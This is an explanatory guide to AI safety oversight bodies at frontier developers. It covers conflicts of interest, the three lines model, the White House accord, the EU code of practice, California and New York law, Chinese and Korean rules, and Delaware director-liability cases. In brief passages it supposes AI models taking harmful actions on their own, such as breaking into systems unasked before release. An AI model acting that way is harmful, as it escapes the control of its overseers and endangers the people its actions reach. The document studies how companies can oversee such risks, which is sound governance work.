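# Oversight bodies for AI safety: what AI developers are required to set up, and how to make it work

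## What an AI safety oversight body is and why developers are asked to have one

An AI safety oversight body is a person, committee or organisation formally responsible for checking how an AI developer handles safety, and is separate from the people who build and sell the models. It can be a committee of the company's directors, a team of employees, an outside auditing firm, or a trust that can appoint directors. These bodies matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Governments have begun to ask these companies for oversight bodies. The European Union did so in a code of practice, and California's attorney general did so in an agreement with OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six firms signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls,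 audits and board oversight in September 2026.

### The conflict of interest

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and is testing whether it can break into computer systems. The company has a safety framework, meaning published rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do at each level of risk. The framework sets a risk threshold, a level of hacking ability above which the company may not release a model without much stronger safeguards. This model scores just below the threshold, but the testers suspect that a few more weeks of work would draw out a higher score. A rival plans to launch a comparable model next week. The executives who must decide whether the score is low enough for release own shares in the company and answer for its revenue.

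After a model is tested, someone still has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough, how much margin for error to allow in the score, and whether the existing safeguards are adequate for release. Even honest people tend to find arguments more convincing when they have a lot to gain from the conclusion, which is why judges step aside from cases involving companies they own shares in. This conflict of interest is the main reason for a separate body, which gives at least part of the judgement to people who do not gain from the release.

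OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in the summer of 2026, whether or not it had a rival's launch date in mind. On 7 August, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its coming model, Astra, and paused some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, it was revising its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, and adding monitoring that uses about 20% extra computing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić,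 2026) reported its release on 4 September.

To its credit, OpenAI slowed down and gave its model a label that no earlier OpenAI model had received. But the same company assessed the model, judged the safeguards, revised the rules and stood to earn the revenue. An outsider cannot tell from the dates whether the safeguards were good enough by September or whether OpenAI had waited as long as it felt it could. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a stand-in makes the final decision, although the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release.

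Competition makes the conflict worse. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) warn that a race between developers can speed up releases and reduce spending on safety. They estimate the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, based on 2024 figures, so a one-month delay takes up more than a quarter of it.

### What outsiders cannot see

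A separate body would still be useful if executives had nothing to gain from a release, because outsiders know little about what happens inside the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, pointed out to Stokel-Walker that companies do not have to publish much about how they govern themselves. Outside specialists test some frontier models, but mostly for particular abilities such as hacking or deception. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks how the whole company is run or whether it follows its own safety framework.

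The gap is widest before release. Staff may use a new model for months before the public knows it exists, and in that time an employee could misuse it, someone could steal it, or the model could take harmful actions by itself. An outside test timed to the launch comes too late to prevent any of these. An oversight body with access to the company's records and staff can investigate earlier.

### How a company is governed

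Shareholders own a company but seldom run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive. The chief executive and the other senior executives, together called management, run the business day to day. The board can question these executives, reject their plans and replace them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes the board as the only body that oversees senior management's decisions, and as a check on the temptation to favour short-term results.

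Most boards delegate detailed subjects to committees, which are small groups of directors. An audit committee, for example, oversees the accounts and often risk in general, while some companies, particularly in finance, have a dedicated risk committee. A company can set up a board committee for AI safety in the same way. Like the full board, such a committee is weakened because its outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, stresses this problem in his study of AI companies, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Even a committee with all the legal powers it needs may learn about a bad test result only if an executive mentions it.

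Two legal arrangements complicate this picture at the leading AI companies. The first is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm both take this form. It lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but they decide how to balance the two, so it helps only as far as they choose to prioritize safety.

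The other arrangement is a nonprofit parent, an organisation without shareholders that controls a for-profit company. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI's commercial arm and can appoint and remove all of the commercial arm's directors. In principle, this puts people with a charitable duty above people with a commercial one, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

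### Managing, overseeing and assuring

People often use "oversight" for several different jobs, including managing risk and overseeing the people who manage it. Managing risk means taking measures such as testing a model, building a filter against dangerous requests, guarding the model's files against theft, and deciding whether to release the model or wait. Auditors call these measures controls. An overseer decides how much risk the company may take, checks whether management is keeping within that limit, and steps in if it is not.

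Assurance means checking whether the controls work and reporting the result to someone who can act on it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines it as a statement meant to raise confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management and controls, measured against established criteria. The criteria make this definition demanding. It is only an opinion that the safety team is doing good work, but a statement that the team ran every test the safety framework requires, on the version of the model that customers received, is assurance if someone has checked that it is true. A useful assurance report will sometimes lower confidence, for example by showing that the tests covered an earlier version.

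Mixing up these jobs causes predictable problems. An engineer who certifies a filter she designed is judging her own work. To avoid this problem, the IIA expects internal auditors to decline to give assurance on anything they run or recently ran. A board committee that hears only management's presentations has no independent assurance, and tends to learn only what management chooses to tell it. Even an excellent audit report is of little use if it goes to people with no power to change anything.

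Anyone who has to set up an oversight body should decide early what job it will do. A board committee provides oversight, while an external auditor, hired to assess whether the safety controls work, provides assurance. An internal safety team checks controls and makes sure colleagues fix the problems found. Its role needs to be defined more carefully because it is closer to management.

### The three lines model

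Companies usually divide this work using the three lines model, which spread through banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks. The second line is specialists who advise them, monitor the risks and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. The board sits above the three lines, and external auditors are outside the company.

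Take a developer that worries about its model helping criminals write malicious software.

- **First line:** the research and product teams build a filter that blocks such requests, and they test it.
- **Second line:** a risk team under a chief risk officer sets the standard that the filter must meet. It notices that the testers tried requests only in English and asks for more.
- **Third line:** internal audit looks at whether anyone repeated the tests after the last change to the model, and whether the risk team's objection led to anything. The head of internal audit takes the findings to the board's audit committee, if necessary with no executives in the room.

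The internal auditors in this example need access to the records and a boss who is not the engineers' boss, but they need not be better at computer security than the engineers. So that the auditors have a separate boss, the IIA wants the board, not the chief executive, to hire and fire the head of internal audit. The IIA also says that second-line specialists are never fully independent of management, whatever the organisation chart looks like, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. A developer's internal safety team will usually be in this position. The IIA issued a new version of the model on 8 July 2026, announced among its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new version keeps the core structure.

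In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed the model. But Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence is about internal audit alone. For example, in a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions.

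Critics of the model's record in banks also say that the monitors were often too close to the profit-making staff and lacked the skill to challenge them. They add that with several layers of checking, everyone can assume someone else is in charge. The model is best used to find jobs that nobody has been assigned. In 2022, Schuett saw no sign that the large technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it, although the large technology companies did have internal audit teams.

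### Four questions to ask of any body

A body's title reveals little about its value. Four questions reveal more:

1. Who appoints it?
2. What may it stop?
3. What does it see?
4. Who acts if it fails?

The first consideration is who appoints and removes members, because a member whom the chief executive can dismiss will find it hard to oppose the chief executive. Anthropic addresses this with a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. However, the founders helped choose the initial trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could protect the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

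An oversight body's power to stop a developer's plans ranges from none, where it only advises, to a right to block a release. The exact wording that grants this power is worth checking, because if the documents don't specify who decides, the decision probably rests with management, as it normally does. Frazier, for example, had seen no explicit rule at Anthropic requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

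An oversight body's work is limited by the information it sees. Schuett cites research on banks which found that risk specialists may not realise they see only what the business teams choose to show them. A body that can request any document and talk to any employee without a manager present is much harder to mislead than one that waits for a quarterly report.

People easily forget that an oversight body needs someone behind it, such as a court, a regulator or a trust that can replace the directors, who will step in when it yields to pressure or stops doing its job. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode is good evidence that a legal power can fail when the people a company depends on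 refuse to accept its use. We can learn little from it about how boards handle dangerous models, because an independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust and not a concern about AI safety.

### Can a company police itself?

Many people think a company cannot police itself, and so doubt that any of this can work. Shareholders or founders choose most directors. Employees depend on the company for their salaries, and external auditors depend on it for their fees. The company also writes the safety framework that everyone checks it against, and can rewrite it when a threshold is near, as OpenAI did with Astra. Even advocates of internal checks accept much of this. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) lists capture by senior management among the main limitations of its proposal, and Schuett's earlier study cites research on other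 industries in which internal auditors sided with the managers they were meant to watch.

The strongest argument for an internal oversight body is that outside regulators depend on someone inside the company who knows the facts. A regulator may have the legal power to demand documents, but it has to know which ones to demand. If a safety researcher warned during training that a test was unreliable, an official who reads the published results months later has no reason to ask about the warning. Schuett makes a similar case about external auditors, who may lack context and access to sensitive information, and who see the company only at one moment. An internal body can follow a model from training to release, record who objected to what, and hear employees' concerns.

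This reply justifies an internal body that works together with outside enforcement. The objection still applies in full to a body whose findings only management sees. Banking has a precedent for combining internal oversight with outside enforcement. In some countries, the law requires financial institutions to give their risk specialists direct access to the board, so an outside authority protects the independence of the insiders it relies on.

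## Which laws and agreements call for an oversight body

As of December 2026, no federal or Californian statute requires a frontier developer to set up a body dedicated to AI safety, and New York's new law won't either. The White House accord calls for a board committee, but companies joined it voluntarily. The European Union's code of practice describes an oversight committee in some detail, and a company that rejects the code must satisfy the regulator another way. China requires some companies to form a committee to oversee research ethics in general. Delaware company law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, has no rules specific to AI, but directors risk a lawsuit if they make no attempt to monitor the central dangers of their business.

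Anyone working out what a particular company is required to do should read the laws and agreements themselves, because summaries tend to replace "may" and "aim to" with "must". Readers should check which companies the text covers, what body it describes, how independent and powerful that body has to be, when it has to be in place, and what happens if a company never sets it up.

### The White House accord

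President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not join. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord concerns today's models.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. It commits each company to four layers:

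1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into systems unasked;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls;
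4. an "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The board committee is the oversight body in the full sense. It has a right to receive reports and a duty to ensure that repairs are made, but the accord doesn't explicitly let it stop training or block a release. A committee that can't give orders can do little to ensure repairs, so a company that takes the fourth layer seriously will have to write those powers into the committee's charter.

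The word "independent" also needs a definition. Listed American companies already have one from their stock exchange, which mostly concerns jobs, payments and family ties. The New York Stock Exchange does not treat even a large shareholding as disqualifying by itself, so a director whose fortune depends on the next model's launch could sit on the safety committee. The fourth layer also mentions internal auditors, but the first three layers never set them up by name. If the internal team is supposed to fill that role, it will audit repairs it arranged, which is the conflict the IIA's rules are meant to prevent.

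The use of outside auditors raises a similar problem. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to assess a developer, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord.

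The September text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Each company promised to form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The December list of companies names SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX had bought xAI earlier in the year.

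The promise about the board committee is weaker. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January to review compliance with the accord. The committee is the only one of the four layers with authority over management, and the only one for which the companies promised no more than an attempt. Stan points out that there is also no date by which the auditors must finish.

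A company could meet every deadline and still have hardly any oversight. For example, it could sign a contract on 30 December with an auditor who starts work in the spring, and give four existing employees the title of internal safety team. Three directors could then meet for an hour at the end of January, hear a presentation from the chief technology officer, and record that the company complies. A company that wants more oversight could have its committee meet the auditor without executives present, and agree in advance on a date for the first audit report.

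A company that does even less faces no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies for misleading consumers. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

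The signatories answer that the accord is a first step. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the same words. There is some support for this view, since the companies settled on dates within ten weeks and agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. Mascellino also notes a clause saying it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the signing as companies already accepting responsibility for safety, which doesn't suggest the administration is in a hurry to go further.

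Several ways of strengthening the accord are under discussion. Trump said at the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Clayton may also let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). American stockbrokers have long worked under such an organisation, which can fine or expel its members. An AI version with similar powers could penalise a company for not having a board committee.

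Even now, a signatory that ignores the accord takes some legal risk. If a company says that an independent committee oversees safety, and the committee has never met, investors or customers who were told this may be able to sue over the false statement. That risk gives companies a reason to describe their committees accurately, but not to make them strong.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding on any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest requirements are for companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models are so capable that harm from them could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that the leading developers' main models passed some time ago.

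Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. It does not mention a board, a committee or an auditor. The call for an oversight body comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it. The code's safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, and the eighth covers who inside the company is responsible for what.

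That commitment divides the work into four responsibilities:

- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. The code gives this to a specific committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents. It belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risks, for example the head of research.
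- Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking on them. It goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research, product development or another core business that produces the risk.
- Assurance means reporting on whether the risk measures are adequate. A head of internal audit or someone similar takes charge of this, with help from outside assessors where appropriate, and reports to the board or the independent body.

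This applies the three lines model to AI. It is more precise than the accord because it separates the people who monitor risk from those who provide assurance, and specifies where in the organization each group should be.

Even signatories can depart from the code's detailed pattern, but they must define the four responsibilities and allocate them in a way that suits their structure. A company that follows the pattern is presumed to have met this part of the commitment, while one that departs from it must be ready to explain why its own version works. Smaller companies may give oversight mainly to a single board member.

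The code has few rules on independence. It bars the executive in charge of monitoring from running the risky parts of the business, but does not limit how many shares members of the oversight committee may own or specify who may remove them. It also gives the committee no veto. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, but a chief executive could make that judgement instead of the committee. More usefully, signatories must give everyone with one of the four responsibilities enough staff, money, computing power and access to information to do the job, a requirement the committee can cite if it cannot get test results.

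The list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. The code describes a board committee, and Meta has since joined a voluntary American accord that calls for one.

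A provider that does not follow the code is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with the code's, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. If Meta had no committee overseeing systemic risk, it could argue that its full board did the same work, but it would need evidence, such as agendas and minutes showing that directors received test results and questioned them.

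The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of outside experts, and call for measures to reduce a risk. In serious cases, the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

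The Act imposes fines for breaching its own duties and for refusing to cooperate with the Commission, so a missing committee would not by itself lead to a €3 billion fine. A regulator would have to argue that the company failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and could use the lack of oversight as part of the evidence. When setting a fine, the regulator can also consider the company's commitments under the code. The duty to have an oversight body is therefore indirect, but it is backed by a regulator with enforcement powers, which the accord lacks.

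### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, California's version of the safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches a list of subjects, including risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models.

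SB 53 comes closest to requiring an oversight body in one item on the list, "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that the company carries out these processes. A company could address this item by describing a board committee with a veto, or by writing that a vice-president reviews the framework each quarter. The law sets no minimum number of members and no test of independence. It does require large developers to give employees a way to report dangers anonymously, with regular updates to directors, but that channel is not an oversight body.

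SB 53 therefore requires only disclosure about oversight bodies, but a company must follow what it discloses. If a developer's published framework requires a board committee to review every frontier model before release, and the developer releases one without that review, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Dissolving the committee would probably count as a material change.

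The drawback is that a vague framework carries less legal risk for the company than a precise one, so a cautious lawyer will prefer "senior leadership considers relevant risks" to "the committee votes, and a majority must approve". A penalty of $1 million is also tiny for companies that spend billions on training. The law will probably affect oversight mainly through publicity, because journalists, employees and investors can compare frameworks and ask why one company's committee has a veto and another's has none. Its effect will also depend heavily on how closely state officials read the documents they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) predicts that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

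The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to name senior personnel responsible for compliance, but not to set up an independent body. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments replaced its safety protocol with a published framework modelled on California's. The amended law has the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law and the same language about internal governance practices.

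The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its maximum penalties, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are higher than SB 53's. It also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services. That department supervises banks and insurers, so its staff are used to asking who on a board is responsible for a risk. The governance clause doesn't let the new office order a developer to form a committee, but the office may review frameworks more strictly than the statute's wording suggests.

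Congress could override these state duties, and some members have already tried. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has passed no replacement for these laws, and Duball describes it as at an impasse at the end of September 2026, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made the principles in an earlier House report obsolete and that consensus was elusive.

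Not every federal bill would require developers to have an oversight body. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, concentrates on checks from outside the company and would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. For now, a developer will find its duties under American law in state law, including the law of the state where it is incorporated. OpenAI also has duties under its settlement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

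### China and South Korea

China has the most direct requirement to form a committee. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review in 2023, which took effect that December. They apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An organisation that works in the life sciences, medicine, AI or a similar field must set up an ethics review committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations may set one up if they need it.

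The committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in the relevant science, people with a background in ethics or law, and people from outside the organisation. It must have both men and women. Members serve terms of up to five years and can be reappointed. The organisation must register the committee on a national platform.

This committee also has an approval right, which neither the accord nor the European code gives to an oversight body. Work that requires ethics review may not begin until the committee approves it, and the committee can ask for changes or refuse. For some activities, the organisation must then get a second review from a panel of outside experts. The government's list of these activities includes algorithms able to mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake.

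In 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies added trial measures specific to AI. The measures keep the committee as the usual reviewer but let a company entrust a review to an outside ethics service centre. This may help a small company with no ethicists, but the centre may depend on its clients for income, as external auditors do.

On paper, a Chinese ethics committee is stronger than an American safety committee, but the difference may matter less in practice. The company appoints the committee, and one or two outsiders among seven members cannot outvote the rest. It is open to argument whether a given project is "ethically sensitive" and so needs review at all. The committee looks at fairness, privacy and social effects as well as danger, and a review at the start of a project may reveal little about what the finished model can do. The 2023 measures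 also leave punishment largely to other laws and to whichever authority supervises the organisation, so it is hard to say what penalty a company would face for failing to form a committee.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 28 allows organisations to set up "private autonomous" AI ethics committees but does not require them to. An organisation that sets one up can decide how to do so, provided that the members are not all of one sex and include someone able to judge social and ethical questions and someone who does not work for the organisation.

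A separate article of the Korean act, which matters more to frontier developers, applies to companies whose AI systems exceed a computing threshold that the government set at 10²⁶ operations. These companies must identify and reduce risks throughout each AI system's life and run a risk management system that can respond to accidents. The act does not require an independent overseer. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to affect a large developer's decisions. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

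### Delaware company law

The oldest of these duties comes from Delaware's courts, which decide what directors owe to companies incorporated there. Many large American companies are Delaware corporations, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board's attention. They must also respond to the warnings it produces. A shareholder who believes they failed can sue them on the company's behalf.

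Such claims almost always failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder obtained the board's records and found no committee in charge of food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to tell the board about contamination. Managers had received worrying test results for years, but the minutes did not show that the directors ever heard about them.

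The company answered that it had complied with food regulations and that managers had kept the board informed about general operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found this inadequate and allowed the case to proceed. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

Two years later, the state's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk, and the board had no regular time set aside to discuss safety and no system for receiving employees' concerns. Managers sometimes mentioned safety, usually when it affected production or the company's reputation.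 The directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations and legal problem. The judge refused to dismiss the claim against them, and in 2021 they settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

Neither court found the directors liable. Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and both cases ended in settlements. But the rulings show fairly clearly what a plaintiff will look for after a disaster. A board is at legal risk if it had no safety committee, no regular agenda item on safety and no rule for reporting safety problems to it.

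Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI models about as heavily as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so its directors can hardly claim that safety is a minor operational matter. The argument is somewhat weaker for Google or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. It does not apply directly to SpaceX, which reincorporated in Texas in 2024.

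A later case shows how little may be enough to escape liability. Hackers got into the software company SolarWinds and used its product to reach thousands of customers, and shareholders sued the directors. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business but dismissed the case in 2022. The board had assigned two committees to oversee cybersecurity. They did it poorly, and one didn't report to the full board on it for over two years, but the court did not regard this as bad faith. The court also stressed that the company had not broken any law. Delaware judges are reluctant to hold directors liable just because a business risk turned out badly.

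Under SB 53, a large AI developer that breaks its published framework now breaks the law, so a shareholder could accuse its directors of ignoring legal violations, not merely of misjudging a risk. No court has yet ruled on this argument, but it gives boards a reason to check that the company follows its framework.

Delaware law gives a board a strong reason to set up a committee but less reason to make it effective. The duty belongs to directors, so a team of employees or an outside panel cannot fulfill it unless its findings reach the board. Shareholders bring the claims, usually after the damage has happened, and any money recovered goes to the company. People harmed by a model would have to rely on some other law. Since 2025, Delaware has limited most shareholder requests for records to formal documents such as minutes and board materials, so an unrecorded discussion may do little to protect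 the directors.

### Combining the duties

Most frontier developers fall under several of these regimes at once. For example, suppose a Delaware company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and sells it in Europe. Even if it did not sign the White House accord, it must describe its governance under California law now and under New York law from January. It must also meet Article 55 in Europe, through the code or by other means, and under Delaware law its directors need a working system for hearing about safety.

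One board committee can serve all of these purposes if the company designs it to meet the most demanding text on each point. The European code best describes who should do what, and Delaware's cases show the need for regular meetings, reporting rules and minutes. The company can then describe the committee in its Californian framework, once it is sure it can keep every promise it makes there. None of these sources would oblige the company to give the committee a veto, so it would have to decide for itself whether to do so.

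| Source | Who it covers | Body | Independence and powers | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | "Independent" auditor and committee, without a definition; committee receives reports and ensures repairs; no explicit veto | Team and auditor by 31 December 2026; companies "aim" for a committee meeting by 31 January 2027 | None |
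| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk; the code binds only signatories | Board committee or other independent body, as the code's recommended pattern | Monitoring executive may not run the risky business; resources and access to information; no veto | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaches of the Act |
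| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | None; company must publish its internal governance practices | Company decides, then must follow what it published | Since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | None; company must publish its internal governance practices | Company decides, then must follow what it published | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
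| China, ethics review measures | Organisations whose research touches on ethically sensitive areas, including AI companies | Mandatory ethics committee of at least seven | Some outside members; approval right over work that needs review | Since December 2023; AI-specific measures in 2026 | Depends on other laws and the supervising authority |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Any organisation that chooses to have a committee | Optional ethics committee | At least one outsider; company decides its powers | Since 22 January 2026 | None for having no committee |
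| Delaware company law | Directors of Delaware corporations | No set form; a board-level system for monitoring critical risks | Directors must make a good-faith effort and respond to warnings | Already in force | Shareholder lawsuits against directors |

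## Choosing the form of the body

An oversight body can be a named officer, an internal council of executives, a committee of the board, an outside trust or foundation, or an advisory panel of outsiders. US government agencies that use AI have their own form, the AI governance board. The White House accord and the European code both favour a board committee but let companies add other bodies.

People inside a company know its models best and can decide within hours, but they work for the chief executive. Outsiders are freer to object, but they learn about problems late and usually can't stop anything. For most frontier developers, the best starting point is a board committee with a named officer who reports to it, because the committee has legal authority and the officer knows what happens day to day. An outside trust is worth the extra trouble if the company wants a check that its own directors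 can't abolish. An advisory panel is a poor choice as the only body.

### The design choices

The most detailed guide comes from Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*. By "ethics board" they mean any group meant to promote ethical behaviour at a company, which could be a committee of employees or a separate legal entity. It is distinct from the board of directors. They divide the design into five choices:

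1. **Responsibilities:** the group could advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, help to assess risks, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethical principles, or hear from whistleblowers.
2. **Legal structure:** it could be part of the company, or a separate entity that has a contract with the company.
3. **Composition:** someone has to appoint the members, and the rules must settle how many there are, how they leave and how much time they give.
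4. **Decision-making:** the rules must cover voting, the minimum attendance for a vote, who can call a meeting, and whether the company has to obey.
5. **Resources:** the group needs money, information and perhaps its own outside experts.

Each choice limits the others. Members who review how a company manages risk must know the company well, which rules out a panel that meets only twice a year. A group that reviews releases needs the right to call its own meetings, because otherwise the company can exclude it during an emergency by not calling one.

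Schuett and colleagues also warn that a demanding quorum or majority biases a board towards inaction. How much this matters depends on what happens when the board does nothing. A missed quorum delays a release that needs the board's approval, but allows a release to go ahead if the board has to vote to stop it.

Legal structure probably matters most. An internal group gets information easily, but management can disband it. A contract can oblige a company to follow an external group's decisions, but Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept that. They seem to have been right, as no frontier developer is known to have signed a contract that lets an outside panel make the final decision on releases. Their scheme is less useful for committees of directors, because they treat the board of directors mainly as the recipient of the ethics board's advice. Governments and companies have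 put much of their effort into those committees since 2023.

### A named officer

The simplest form is one senior employee who makes sure the company follows its safety framework. Anthropic calls this person the Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company promised to appoint one in the first version of its framework, from 2023. The position remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version Anthropic (2026) listed in December.

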